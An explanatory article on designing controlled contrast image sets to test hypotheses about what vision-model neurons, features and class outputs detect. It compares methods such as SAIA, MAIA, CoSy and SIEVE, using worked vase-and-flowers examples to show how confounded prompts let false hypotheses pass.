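# Controlled contrast prompt sets for testing what vision-model features detect

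## Why interpretability claims need designed test images

A controlled contrast set is two groups of images that researchers use to test a claim about what a vision model responds to. Every image in one group contains the thing the claim is about, every image in the other lacks it, and the rest of the scene varies in both. Usually, a language model writes prompts and a text-to-image model turns them into pictures, which the vision model under test then processes. If the claim is right, the first group should produce clearly stronger responses than the second.

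The technique is used in interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain in human terms how a trained model arrives at its outputs. A typical claim is that an image classifier recognises vases partly by the flowers in them. If that is true, the classifier will do worse on empty vases, and high overall accuracy can hide this weakness. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) uses this example to introduce SAIA, a language-model agent that searches for such dependencies.

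### Units, responses and hypotheses

A vision model takes in an image as pixel values. Each layer computes new numbers from earlier ones, and the last layer outputs, for example, one score for each kind of object. The researcher picks a place in the model where every image produces a single number. That place is a *unit*, and the number is its *response* to the image.

A unit may be a neuron in the network, a learned feature direction, or a class output such as the score for "vase". A feature direction is a weighted combination of many neurons that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the first. The same tests work on all three types of unit because they require only one number per image.

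Units are worth describing because some of them match concepts people have words for. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, compared the activity of each unit in a scene classifier with a range of visual concepts and found matching units for many different objects. In this setting, a *hypothesis* is a statement in words of what makes a unit respond strongly.

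Most hypotheses come from the images that excite the unit most. The researcher runs a large image collection through the model, keeps the images with the highest responses, and asks a person or another model what they have in common. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, give a precise version. If *f*(*x*) is a neuron's response to an input *x*, the neuron's exemplar set is

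*E* = { *x* : *f*(*x*) > *η* },

where *η* is a threshold. In practice they keep 15 images per neuron, put the threshold at the 99th percentile of the neuron's responses, and mask each image to mark the regions where the neuron was active. They showed such sets, from about 20,000 units in seven models, to three people each, and trained a captioning model on the answers. Their system, MILAN, then looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

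log *p*(*d* | *E*) − log *p*(*d*).

The first term is large when a person would likely give these images that description. The second term lowers the value of descriptions that people would give to almost any neuron, such as "objects".

This can produce quite specific labels. For example, one neuron in a scene classifier responded to patches of grass near animals, but not to grass with no animals nearby. The claim about grass with no animals nearby concerns images outside the exemplar set, but the formula has no term for images with weak responses. The masks provide a little evidence about this claim because they leave parts of each picture unmarked, but pictures of meadows without animals would provide much more.

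### What the strongest images leave open

Suppose a researcher collects the 15 images with the highest vase scores, and each of them shows a vase of flowers standing in a room. The hypothesis that the classifier relies on flowers fits all 15. So does the hypothesis that it relies on indoor settings, and so do several others:

| The score is high when the vase... | Flowers, indoors | Flowers, outdoors | No flowers, indoors | No flowers, outdoors |
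|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds flowers | high | high | low | low |
| stands indoors | high | low | high | low |
| holds flowers and stands indoors | high | low | low | low |
| holds flowers or stands indoors | high | high | high | low |
| is a vase of any kind | high | high | high | high |

All 15 images come from the first column, where all the rows agree, so looking at 100 such images instead would not help tell the rows apart. The absence of images from the other columns in the top 15 gives some information, but only if the collection had plenty of them. It may not have, because most photographs of vases show flowers and most show a room.

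Li and colleagues built artificial detectors with known dependencies, including some for vases. One gives its full score only to vases with flowers, another only to vases in a living room, and a third only to ceramic vases. Two more combine flowers with a home setting, one requiring both and the other requiring at least one. A ceramic vase of flowers in a living room should score high on all five, so that image alone wouldn't show which dependency a detector has.

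Trained networks have the same problem. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) describe how a neuron that responds to cartons can be labelled "cat" because cats often sit in cartons, and how a spiderweb neuron can be labelled "spider". They observe that most labelling methods still rely on strongly activating images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) had already raised this concern in *Feature Visualization*. They preferred images generated by optimisation to excite a unit, arguing that this separates the causes of a response from things that merely correlate with them.

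The clearest figures on how wrong a plausible description can be come from language models, where the test items are text rather than images. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. All 300 had scored at least 0.8 on the explanation method's own measure, which put them in roughly the top 0.6%. Each explanation was then tested on sentences chosen to expose its errors. Only 64% of the test items that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only half of the items that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. The original scores barely predicted which explanations would do well on these tests (the correlation was −0.1).

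Their account of how this can happen also applies to images. The original score used ten text samples per neuron, five with top activations and five picked at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is false, but only a sample containing "2001" can reveal it. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of finding one among five random samples is about half a percent, so the explanation will nearly always get a perfect score. A designed test takes its items from the explanation, so about half of them contain "2001" and the error shows at once. The percentages come from text neurons in one model and are unlikely to be the same in vision. But flowerless vases are about as rare in random photographs as a given year is in random text, so a score that relies on random photographs will miss errors just as easily.

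One partial fix is to also examine images that activate a feature only weakly. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps for learned feature directions. A language model received evidence about a feature, then picked which of two similar-looking images would activate it more, so guessing would score 50%. On bird photographs, with features from the image encoder DINOv3, the model scored 62.8% with a written description, 66.3% with the images that activated the feature most, and 73.0% with those images plus ones that barely activated it. Adding the weakly activating images raised accuracy in each of the eight combinations of dataset and encoder tested, by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

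Comparing images that activated one feature strongly with images that activated it weakly broadly suggested that it detected pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the tail's pose, its prominence, or the bird being in flight. Gu and colleagues narrowed this down only by changing the feature inside the model and reconstructing the picture, which made the tail whiter.

Choosing weakly activating images by the unit's response is a good way to improve a hypothesis about what the unit detects, but a flawed way to test one. Bouanani and colleagues, for instance, pair each strongly activating image with the most similar image in the collection that produces a below-average response from the unit. The two groups may differ in flowers, setting, lighting or all of these, because nobody chose what would differ between them. The method also depends on the collection containing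 the image needed for the test, and it may not include a vase of umbrellas in a garden.

### Varying the attribute on purpose

A standard remedy in experimental science is to vary the suspected cause deliberately and see whether the effect follows. For the vase classifier, this means putting flowers in some vases and other objects in the rest before anyone knows how the classifier responds.

The vase is the *target concept*, the object that appears in every test image. The flowers are the *tested attribute*, the property that matters according to the hypothesis. Everything else that can differ between images, such as setting, lighting, viewpoint, style and the presence of people, is a *background factor*. A background factor becomes a *confound* when it differs between the two groups of images and could itself explain the difference in response. If all the vases with flowers stand indoors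 and all the others outdoors, setting is a confound, and the experiment has the same defect as the top-activating images.

Language-processing researchers worked out much of this before the image tests existed, and the developers of MAIA, the agent SAIA builds on, cite two papers from that field as forerunners. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) start by observing that ordinary statistics provides no basis for calling a pattern "spurious". A beach in the background does help to predict that a bird is a seagull. On their account, the association is spurious because it comes from confounding, since the beach does not make the bird a seagull.

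To break up such associations in text, researchers paid people to reverse the verdict of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making only necessary changes. The film's genre, for example, stayed the same. A neural network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of the original test reviews but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, where guessing would get about half right. Training on the rewritten reviews alone did not solve the problem, as the network then classified only 62.5% of the originals correctly. When trained on both kinds, it classified 81.7% of the originals and 92.0% of the rewritten reviews correctly.

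The term "contrast set" comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), which addresses systematic gaps in test data. In one well-known dataset of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where the first sentence implies the second, so a model can score well by exploiting those words. A photo collection in which every vase holds flowers has the same kind of gap.

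The remedy proposed by Gardner and colleagues starts from a single test item *x* with correct answer *y*. They gather items *x′* within a small distance of it, mostly ones whose correct answer *y′* differs from *y*, to form a contrast set. Experts judge the distance by eye. For example, one item pairs two photographs with a sentence stating that two similarly coloured and posed chow dogs are face to face in one of them. Changing "two" to "three" makes the sentence false, and so does swapping a photograph for a similar one in which the dogs stand differently. Across ten datasets, models did worse on contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues also state a limit that applies to every later version of the method. A failure on a contrast set shows that the model goes wrong near that item, but a success cannot confirm that it is right, because no one can try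 all the nearby items.

The idea changes somewhat when applied to vision-model units. A sentence about chow dogs is true or false, but a neuron has no correct response to a vase, so the prediction has to come from the hypothesis. A surprising response therefore counts against the hypothesis, not the model. Gardner's items are also near-copies of one original, whereas a controlled contrast set lets background factors vary widely within both groups and requires only that none of them correlate with the tested attribute. The result covers many kinds of scene but is noisier, because no image has an exact match to compare it with.

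### The procedure in outline

The hypothesis is that the vase classifier gives higher scores when the vase holds flowers. A language model is given this hypothesis and writes two lists of prompts, ten each in the version by Li and colleagues. The *high set* contains the prompts, and later the images, that should get strong responses if the hypothesis is true, such as tulips in a glass vase on a kitchen table or roses in a stone vase on a garden wall. The *low set* contains those that should get weak responses. Its prompts must still include a vase, because a low score for a picture of a bus would show only that the classifier can tell a bus from a vase.

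There are two ways to prompt for an image without flowers. A *negation-based prompt* states the absence explicitly, as in "a vase without flowers". A *substitution prompt* names something else in place of the flowers, as in "a vase holding paintbrushes". The choice matters because a text-to-image model then generates images from the prompts, and the images do not always match the wording.

The vision model then gives each of the 20 pictures a score. Li and colleagues use a threshold to sort the scores into high and low, and count how often the result matches the prediction. The share of matches is the *predictiveness score*. If nine of the ten flower pictures score high and eight of the ten others score low, the predictiveness score is 17 out of 20, or 0.85. A hypothesis unrelated to the classifier would get about 0.5 on average, because half of the pictures are predicted to score high and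 half low.

A poor result can still be informative if the background factors varied enough. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the agent had concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings. The test images did not support this, but the highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting directly with the bear, which gave the agent its next hypothesis. In the vase example, the paintbrushes in the low set might score high on the kitchen table and low on the garden wall. Flowers alone could not explain that, and the researcher would have reason to suspect the fourth row of the table, where either flowers or a room is enough for a high score.

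## Which comparison images can prove a hypothesis wrong

Some published tests of a hypothesis compare images of a concept with random photographs, unrelated scenes such as buses and fields, or nothing at all, rather than with a controlled contrast set. A wrong hypothesis can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a pass means little without knowing what the comparison images were.

A hypothesis about what a unit detects can be wrong because some images that fit it produce a weak response, or because some that don't fit it produce a strong one. Images of the concept can reveal only the first error. To reveal the second, the comparison images must include some that strongly activate the unit even though they don't fit the hypothesis.

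Suppose a neuron of unknown function gives the following average responses on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented.

| | With flowers | Without flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Vase | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| No vase | 0.85 | 0.10 |

This neuron detects flowers. Adding flowers raises the response by 0.70 or 0.75, while adding a vase raises it by 0.10 at most. But a researcher who has seen only the strongest images, all of them vases of flowers, might propose "vase" or "vase with flowers" instead. "Vase" is wrong in both ways, because empty vases fit it and score 0.20, while loose flowers do not fit it and score 0.85. "Vase with flowers" is wrong only in the second way, which makes it much harder to catch:

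| Comparison images | Their average response | Exposes "vase"? | Exposes "vase with flowers"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Only if many test vases are empty | No |
| Random photographs | about 0.10 | Only if many test vases are empty | No |
| Unrelated generated scenes | 0.10 | Only if many test vases are empty | No |
| Vases without flowers | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| Flowers without a vase | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |

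### Concept images with no comparison set

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIEVE, a method that labels neurons with hypotheses of a few words and then checks those labels without any comparison images. SIEVE first runs a large photo collection through the model. To remove neurons with no clear preference, it drops any neuron whose 99th-percentile response is less than 10 times its median response. For each remaining neuron, it takes the 20 photos with the strongest responses, crops each to the region where the neuron was most active, and groups similar crops, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into comparable vectors, then picks the two best-matching concepts for each group from a fixed list.

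To check a concept, SIEVE generates many pictures of it with a text-to-image model and counts how many get a response as strong as the top 1% of the photographs did. It discards concepts that score below average. For example, the images that most strongly activated one neuron in the classifier ResNet-18 suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26% of the beard pictures reached the threshold, compared with 98% of the coat pictures, so the beard label was probably wrong.

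This kind of check can even catch a wrong label that comes from two things appearing together, provided the text-to-image model draws one without the other. Bouanani and colleagues generated pictures for several candidate labels of their spiderweb neuron. The neuron responded strongly to the pictures for "spider web" but not to those for "spider" or "garden spider", presumably because many of those spiders had little or no web around them. If the text-to-image model had put a large web behind every spider, the label "spider" would have passed the check.

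The same goes for "vase" in the invented example. If half of the generated vases hold flowers, the average response is 0.55, which might cast doubt on the hypothesis. If nearly all of them do, the average is close to 0.90. The hypothesis "vase with flowers" passes in both cases, because every picture that fits it scores about 0.90, however many are generated.

Ji and colleagues justify SIEVE's verification step by pointing to controlled experiments in neuroscience. But a controlled experiment includes a condition without the suspected cause, and SIEVE's check does not. The check also applies a 1% threshold taken from photographs to generated pictures. If a neuron responded to something generated pictures have in common, such as a glossy finish, every concept would pass.

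### Random photographs as the control

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a neuron's label by generating pictures of the labeled concept and measuring how far the neuron's responses to them exceed its responses to a control set of ordinary photographs. The control set is typically a balanced selection of the classes in a validation set. This comparison prevents a label from scoring well just because the neuron responds strongly to everything.

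One test of the method used classifier outputs, where the correct label is the name of the class. It covered 50 outputs from each of four classifiers and compared control photographs with generated pictures of the correct label and of a randomly chosen label. Pictures of the correct label got a stronger response than the control photograph in 98% to 99% of pairs on average, and pictures of a random label did so in 44% to 49%. The random-label pictures also came from a text-to-image model, so if a generated look raised these outputs in general, they would have beaten the photographs more than half the time. They did not, though neurons inside the network might behave differently.

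A random label is almost completely wrong, so this check does not test how the method handles a label that is nearly right. Photographs that could show the label "vase with flowers" to be wrong are also rare in a random sample. If 2% of the control photographs showed flowers without a vase and the rest showed neither, the control average in the invented example would rise from 0.10 to 0.115, still far below the concept images' 0.90.

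### Unrelated scenes and rival labels

The agent MAIA uses a vision-language model to write and run its own experiments on a neuron. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, describe how it can generate fairly fine contrasts while it investigates, such as a bow tie on a pet and a bow tie on a child. The test they use to evaluate the finished labels is coarser. It compares MAIA's label for a neuron with one from MILAN, the captioning system that works from the strongest images, and one from a human expert:

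1. One instance of GPT-4 receives each label and writes seven prompts for images that should strongly activate the neuron, plus seven neutral prompts unrelated to the label. For the label "intricate masks", the first seven include a Venetian mask and a tribal mask, and the neutral ones include a red bus and a field of flowers.
2. The 14 prompts from each of the three labels go into a common pool of 42.
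3. A second instance of GPT-4 goes through the pool for each label and picks the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. The text-to-image model DALL-E 3 draws the prompts, and the researchers average the neuron's responses over each group of seven.

If a label is good, the feature's average response should be high for images generated from the prompts that fit the label best and low for images generated from the prompts that fit it least. Since both groups consist of generated images, a general response to such images would raise both averages without changing the difference between them.

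Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete labels. Rott Shaham and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both trains and dogs, for which one method has found only "trains". If each label were tested only on its own 14 prompts, "trains" would be tested on seven prompts for trains and seven for other scenes, such as buses and fields, and would pass. The pool can also include dog prompts written for another method's label. The second GPT-4 may pick one of these as a prompt that does not fit "trains", and the neuron's strong response to it will show that the label is incomplete.

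How much this lowers the result depends on the pool. Suppose the other two labels are "dogs" and a second "trains". The pool then holds 14 train prompts, 7 dog prompts and 21 neutral ones, assuming no neutral prompt shows a train or a dog. A quarter of the 28 prompts that do not fit "trains" show dogs, so if each is equally likely to be chosen, a set of seven would include 1.75 dog prompts on average. If the neuron's response is 0.90 to dogs and 0.10 to neutral scenes (again invented), the average for the least-fitting prompts rises from 0.10 to 0.30.

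If neither of the other methods had included dogs in its label, the pool would contain no dog prompts and "trains" would pass with the full gap. The same label for the same neuron can therefore get a different result depending on which other labels are in the test. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the method mainly discriminates between labelling procedures. The other methods are also quite likely to miss the same things, because MILAN uses only the images that activate a neuron most strongly and MAIA often starts with them.

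Pooling is much less effective at catching a label that is too narrow. Suppose the three labels for the invented flower neuron are "vase", "vase with flowers" and "flowers". The pool now contains some prompts for flowers without a vase, which could show that "vase with flowers" is too narrow. But the second GPT-4 has to choose the prompts that fit *least*, and it will probably pick a red bus over a bunch of tulips, because the tulips are closer to "vase with flowers". The narrow label then gets 0.90 for its best-fitting prompts and 0.10 for its least-fitting ones. The correct label, "flowers", gets slightly less than 0.90 for its best-fitting prompts because some of them show flowers without a vase, so the wrong label scores slightly higher overall.

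Unrelated scenes may or may not be a stricter comparison than random photographs. They remove the difference between generated and photographed images, and pooling adds some pictures that are likely to excite the neuron. But a large random sample contains many kinds of subject, including dogs that no labelling method proposed, whereas a language model asked to write prompts unrelated to "trains" may never produce one about a dog. Neither comparison can separate "vase" from "vase with flowers", because images of either can score far above an image of a bus.

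Some of the artificial neurons that Rott Shaham and colleagues built for their evaluation respond to one thing only when another is present. One responds to a dog only if the picture also contains a leash. To find out that the leash matters, a researcher needs a picture of a dog without one.

### The same object without the attribute

The low sets used by Li and colleagues consist of such pictures, which show the object without the attribute. In the invented example, the vases without flowers score 0.20, which rules out "vase". The result no longer depends on how often the text-to-image model draws an empty vase by chance.

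When a hypothesis names two attributes, the low set needs some images that lack only one of them. Suppose the hypothesis is that a bench detector relies on benches being wooden and standing on a beach, when in fact only the wood matters. If the low set consists of metal benches in parks, they all score low, as predicted, and the false hypothesis passes the test. Wooden benches in parks would show that it is wrong, because they score high even though they aren't on a beach.

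SAIA's low sets include such images. Li and colleagues tested the agent on ten artificial detectors with two dependencies each, five of which responded fully only when both attributes were present. SAIA found both attributes in four of those five, while a version of MAIA with the same tools found both in none. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the low sets, which seems plausible. But SAIA can also revise its conclusion and run more experiments after a poor result, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two advantages.

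The other five detectors responded fully to either attribute. SAIA found both attributes in only one of them, and MAIA again found both in none. Li and colleagues think the agent probably stops once it has found one attribute. A small low set makes this easy. For example, a detector might give high scores to wooden benches and to any bench on a beach, while the hypothesis is just "wooden benches". The low set contains ten metal, stone or plastic benches in assorted places. If one of them is on a beach, it scores high and the other nine score low, so 19 of the 20 test images match the prediction. The exception is the only sign of the second attribute, and it is easy to dismiss as noise.

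### When the attribute must also appear alone

Only images of flowers without a vase can distinguish the hypothesis "vase with flowers" from "flowers". The first predicts a weak response to these images, and the second predicts a strong one. Adding more images of vases doesn't help, because both hypotheses predict a strong response to vases of flowers and a weak one to empty vases. In the invented example, flowers without a vase score 0.85, so a vase is not necessary for a strong response.

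With all four groups, the researcher can also calculate how much the effect of the flowers depends on the vase:

(0.90 − 0.20) − (0.85 − 0.10) = −0.05.

The result is close to zero because flowers have about the same effect with or without a vase. If the neuron needed both, flowers alone might score 0.15, and the result would be (0.90 − 0.20) − (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.65.

The fourth group is necessary when the neuron's function is unknown. The only evidence for including "vase" in the hypothesis is that the strongest images contained vases. Each part of a hypothesis needs its own test, so "wooden bench on a beach" needs three comparison groups, each missing a different part. One group would show wooden objects other than benches on a beach, such as rowing boats.

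A class output is different because its intended function is known. The "vase" score is supposed to detect vases, so comparing vases with and without flowers is enough to test whether flowers change the score. Images of flowers alone would add no information in Li and colleagues' benchmark, because each artificial detector returns a low random score when it does not find the target object.

Trained models offer no such guarantee. SAIA found that CLIP relies on traditional laboratory settings to recognise scientists. The experiment scored each image by its similarity to the text "A picture of a scientist". Pictures of scientists inside and outside laboratories are enough to support this finding. An empty laboratory might also score highly, which would be a different fault, a false alarm. A test cannot detect false alarms if every image contains a scientist, so testing for them requires the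 fourth group for class outputs as well.

Some attributes cannot appear without an object. SAIA also found that YOLOv8, an object detector, favours rear and 45-degree views when detecting bikers. A rear view has to be a view of something, so the fourth group would have to show another subject from behind, such as a pedestrian or a parked car. The result would then depend partly on which substitute the researcher chose.

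### Near misses among real photographs

Bouanani and colleagues pair the most strongly activating photographs with similar, weakly activating images, which can also serve as comparison images. FALCON, a labelling method, introduced the use of such images in 2023. According to Bouanani and colleagues, it extracts one list of concepts from the strongly activating images and another from the similar, weakly activating ones, then deletes from the first list any concept that is also in the second. They consider this brittle because it entirely removes concepts that are partly relevant. Only about 20% of neurons met FALCON's own criteria for explainability, and its developers turned to groups of neurons instead.

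Bouanani and colleagues study single neurons and use near misses at two stages. In the first, they give a vision-language model nine strongly activating images and their nine near misses, and it proposes three concepts that all the strong images share and the near misses lack. For one feature, the strong images showed women in various settings and the near misses mostly showed men, so the model proposed labels about women. Across 200 features, this method produced 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when the model was given only the strong images.

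The second stage, Contrastive Semantic Projection, chooses among the candidate labels. It builds on a method introduced in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which averages the CLIP vectors of a neuron's strongest images and picks the label whose vector is closest. The trouble is that if cats sit in most of the cartons, the average contains a good deal of "cat". So the new method first corrects each strong image *x*⁺ using its near miss *x*⁻:

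*v* = *φ*(*x*⁺) − *γ* ⟨*φ*(*x*⁺), *φ*(*x*⁻)⟩ *φ*(*x*⁻).

*φ* turns an image into a CLIP vector of length 1, and the angle brackets measure how similar two vectors are. The subtracted term is the part of the strong image's vector that points in the same direction as the near miss, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to remove. If the near miss is a cat without a carton, the subtraction removes most of "cat" and leaves "carton". The method then adds up the corrected vectors, weighting images with stronger responses more heavily, and picks the label closest to the sum. Neurons responded about 14% more strongly to generated pictures of the chosen labels than they did with SemanticLens's labels.

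The subtraction can also remove too much. In one case, the strong images showed elephants and the near misses showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting what they had in common removed "animal", and the method chose "elephant tree", which is a plant. With *γ* at 0.5, the label returned to "African elephant". On medical images of skin lesions, full subtraction gave worse labels than no subtraction when the method chose from the standard diagnostic terms, because the near misses were too similar to the strong images (0.96 on average, where 1 means identical). Such close pairs would be an advantage in a test, where fewer differences mean fewer possible explanations.

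Near misses can show that a hypothesis is too broad. If someone has already proposed "vase" for the flower neuron, an empty vase with a weak response is evidence against that hypothesis. But near misses cannot show that a hypothesis is too narrow, because the search admits only images with a below-average response. In the invented example, flowers without a vase score 0.85, so the search would exclude them however similar they looked. The near misses would mostly be empty vases, whose weak responses are consistent with both "flowers" and "vase with flowers".

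Bouanani and colleagues evaluate the finished labels by comparing generated pictures of each label with 500 random photographs, much as CoSy does. This test does not use near misses, so a label that is slightly too narrow could still do well. They suggest generating near misses for collections that lack good ones. A researcher who generates them has to decide what each picture should leave out, and can then include the flowers without a vase.

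## How a language model writes the controlled prompts

SAIA, an agent from Li and colleagues, investigates a classifier until it reaches a conclusion, such as "the classifier gives higher scores to vases that hold flowers". A second language model then turns this conclusion into 20 image prompts to test it. This model receives only the conclusion, the target concept and short instructions, with no record of the earlier experiments, so the instructions largely determine whether the images can prove the conclusion wrong.

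### One round of self-evaluation

Before the test, SAIA can look up the real photographs with the highest scores, generate new images and edit existing ones. Once it has a conclusion, the self-evaluation runs as follows:

1. The second language model receives the target concept and the hypothesis. It returns ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All 20 images must contain the target concept.
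2. A text-to-image model draws the 20 pictures.
3. The classifier scores them.
4. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops and reports its conclusion. Li and colleagues set the required gap empirically.
5. If the gap is too small, the agent receives all 20 pictures with their prompts and scores, plus the ten real photographs that score highest. It then proposes new hypotheses and starts another round.

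The instructions for step 5 tell the agent to group all the high-scoring images, whichever set they came from, look for what they share, and note where similar prompts led to different scores. A background factor that affects the score can therefore become the next hypothesis, but only if it varied among the 20 images.

SAIA runs at most ten rounds. If no hypothesis has passed by then, it returns the one that best matched the classifier's behaviour, which is usually the latest. Most runs end after two to four rounds. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

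### What the template leaves open

Li and colleagues aim for "attribute-controlled diversity", meaning that the tested attribute should stay constant within each set while other visual factors vary. They do not state this explicitly in the template they print for the second language model. Apart from the hypothesis, the numbers of prompts and the output format, the template contains only two instructions about design. One is to spread the prompts over all the cases if the hypothesis covers several, and the other is "Make sure each image only tests ONE bias scenario at a time".

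The second instruction deals with confounds between parts of a hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that the classifier prefers vases with flowers and vases in soft light. A picture of tulips in soft light could score high for either reason, so the prompts should test flowers and light separately. But the instruction doesn't clearly rule out placing all ten flower vases in kitchens, because kitchens are not part of the hypothesis. The template has no line about varying the setting, lighting or viewpoint, or about keeping them similar in the two sets.

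It also has no explicit request for images that lack only one part of a compound hypothesis, such as wooden benches away from a beach. Li and colleagues report that SAIA's low sets do include such images. The language model may have included them because of the instruction to cover all the cases, but a different model might leave them out.

The template also doesn't forbid negation. "A vase without flowers" satisfies every line of it, but text-to-image models often draw what such a prompt excludes. Li and colleagues guarded against this problem in the description of SAIA's image-editing tool, where they warn the agent not to use wording such as "remove" and recommend "replace" instead. They could have added the same warning to the prompt-writing template.

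The printed template describes the classifier as detecting objects "for autonomous driving", so it is presumably the version for the object detector YOLOv8. That phrase might lead the language model to set most of its scenes on roads. This would make the images less varied, but it would not create a confound if it affected both sets equally.

The SAIA paper is also unclear about which models wrote the prompts and generated the images. According to the main text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts and Flux.1-dev generated the images. The appendix names GPT-4o as the prompt writer and marks DALL·E 3 as the image generator "used for the evaluation". Both statements about the image generator may be right, if one refers to the self-evaluation and the other to the final scoring. The statements about the prompt writer are harder to reconcile.

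The choice of image generator can affect the outcome of a test. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels neurons by having a language model propose concepts and a text-to-image model draw them. It tests this method with two image generators, SDXL and FLUX, and evaluates the labels with CoSy, which also used SDXL. Labels found with FLUX scored lower than labels found with SDXL, but the two sets did about equally well on an evaluation that used no generated images.

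### How free writing creates a confound

Suppose a vase classifier relies entirely on the setting, but the hypothesis is that it relies on flowers. It scores any vase 0.90 indoors and 0.30 outdoors (these numbers are invented).

A language model now writes the prompts freely. It puts all ten flower vases on kitchen tables, mantelpieces and hotel desks because cut flowers are usually kept there. The prompts in the low set need another reason to include a vase, so seven of them place it at a pottery market, on a garden wall or at an archaeological dig.

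| | Indoors | Outdoors | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vases with flowers | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Other vases | 3 | 7 | 0.48 |

The gap between the averages is 0.42. If scores above 0.60 count as high, 17 of the 20 pictures match the prediction, which gives a predictiveness score of 0.85. The false hypothesis would probably pass.

If flowers and setting each add a fixed amount to the score, the gap is

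gap = *a* + *s* (*p*ₕ − *p*ₗ),

where *a* is the effect of flowers, *s* is the effect of being indoors, and *p*ₕ and *p*ₗ are the shares of indoor pictures in the high and low sets. Here *a* is 0, *s* is 0.60, and the shares are 1.0 and 0.3, so the whole gap of 0.42 comes from the setting. The same confound can also hide a real effect. If flowers raised the score by 0.42 and being indoors *lowered* it by 0.60, these prompts would produce no gap at all.

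If both sets have the same share of indoor pictures, the second term is zero whatever *s* is, so a researcher doesn't need to know *s* in advance. The same holds for lighting, viewpoint and every other background factor whose effects are additive.

### Giving both sets the same scenes

The simplest way to get equal shares is to choose the scenes first and use each of them twice, once for a vase with flowers and once for a vase with something else. For a small test, the researcher might choose three background factors with two values each:

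| Background factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Setting | kitchen table, garden wall |
| Light | midday sun, evening lamplight |
| Type of vase | glass, ceramic |

There are eight possible combinations. Four of them are enough for a balanced list, and each one leads to a matched pair of prompts:

| Setting | Light | Type of vase | High-set prompt | Low-set prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Sun | Glass | A glass vase of red tulips on a kitchen table in midday sun | A glass vase of red paintbrushes on a kitchen table in midday sun |
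| Kitchen | Lamp | Ceramic | A ceramic vase of white roses on a kitchen table in evening lamplight | A ceramic vase of white feathers on a kitchen table in evening lamplight |
| Garden | Sun | Ceramic | A ceramic vase of yellow daffodils on a garden wall in midday sun | A ceramic vase of yellow pencils on a garden wall in midday sun |
| Garden | Lamp | Glass | A glass vase of purple irises on a garden wall in evening lamplight | A glass vase of purple knitting needles on a garden wall in evening lamplight |

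The classifier that relies on the setting now gives an average of 0.60 to both sets. Half of the pictures match the prediction, as they would by chance, so the hypothesis fails. Every kitchen picture gets 0.90 and every garden picture gets 0.30, which also points to the setting as the real cause.

This last step works because the list is balanced. Each setting appears once with each kind of light and once with each type of vase. If all the glass vases were in the kitchen and all the ceramic ones in the garden, the two sets would still match, and the test of the flowers would still be fair. But nobody could tell whether the high scores in the kitchen came from the room or the glass.

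The contents of the low-set vases vary for a similar reason. If they all held paintbrushes, a gap could mean that flowers raise the score or that paintbrushes lower it. The colours match because flowers tend to be brighter than household objects, and the classifier could be responding to brightness.

A full test needs more scenes than this, and a language model can help think of them. *DIMCIM* (2025), a framework for measuring the diversity of text-to-image models, uses the language model Llama 3.1 to list the types of attribute a subject can have and possible values for each. Llama then adds one value at a time to a plain prompt, skipping any that seem implausible. Skipping is risky in a contrast test, where both prompts in a pair have to be dropped if either one is. If the language model drops the knitting needles on the garden wall as too odd but keeps the irises, the high set has one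 more garden scene than the low set.

The list of background factors also depends on the hypothesis. For example, SAIA found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers. In a test of that claim, the setting is the tested attribute, so the list would contain factors such as the teacher's age, clothing and pose.

Writing every factor on the list into the prompt is safer, because the text-to-image model will fill in any that are missing. Li and colleagues noticed that their image generator almost always drew a man when the prompt was for "a person wearing a tie". Likewise, a prompt that mentions only paintbrushes may produce an artist's studio, and one that mentions only tulips may produce a dining room. The images would then differ in setting even though the prompts differ only in the object.

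Instead of using a fixed list, one can choose the scenes at random. Zaigrajew and colleagues generate their pictures from the template "A realistic photo of a {concept}, {angle}, {lighting}", and sample the angle and the lighting. If the concept does not influence the draw, angle and lighting cannot differ systematically between concepts, but they can still differ by chance when there are few pictures. With ten pictures per set and an even chance of each being indoors, the difference *p*ₕ − *p*ₗ has a standard deviation of about 0.22. This gives the classifier that relies on the setting a spurious gap of around 0.13 in a typical test. Using the same ten random scenes for both sets removes this gap.

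### Changing one thing in a fixed scene

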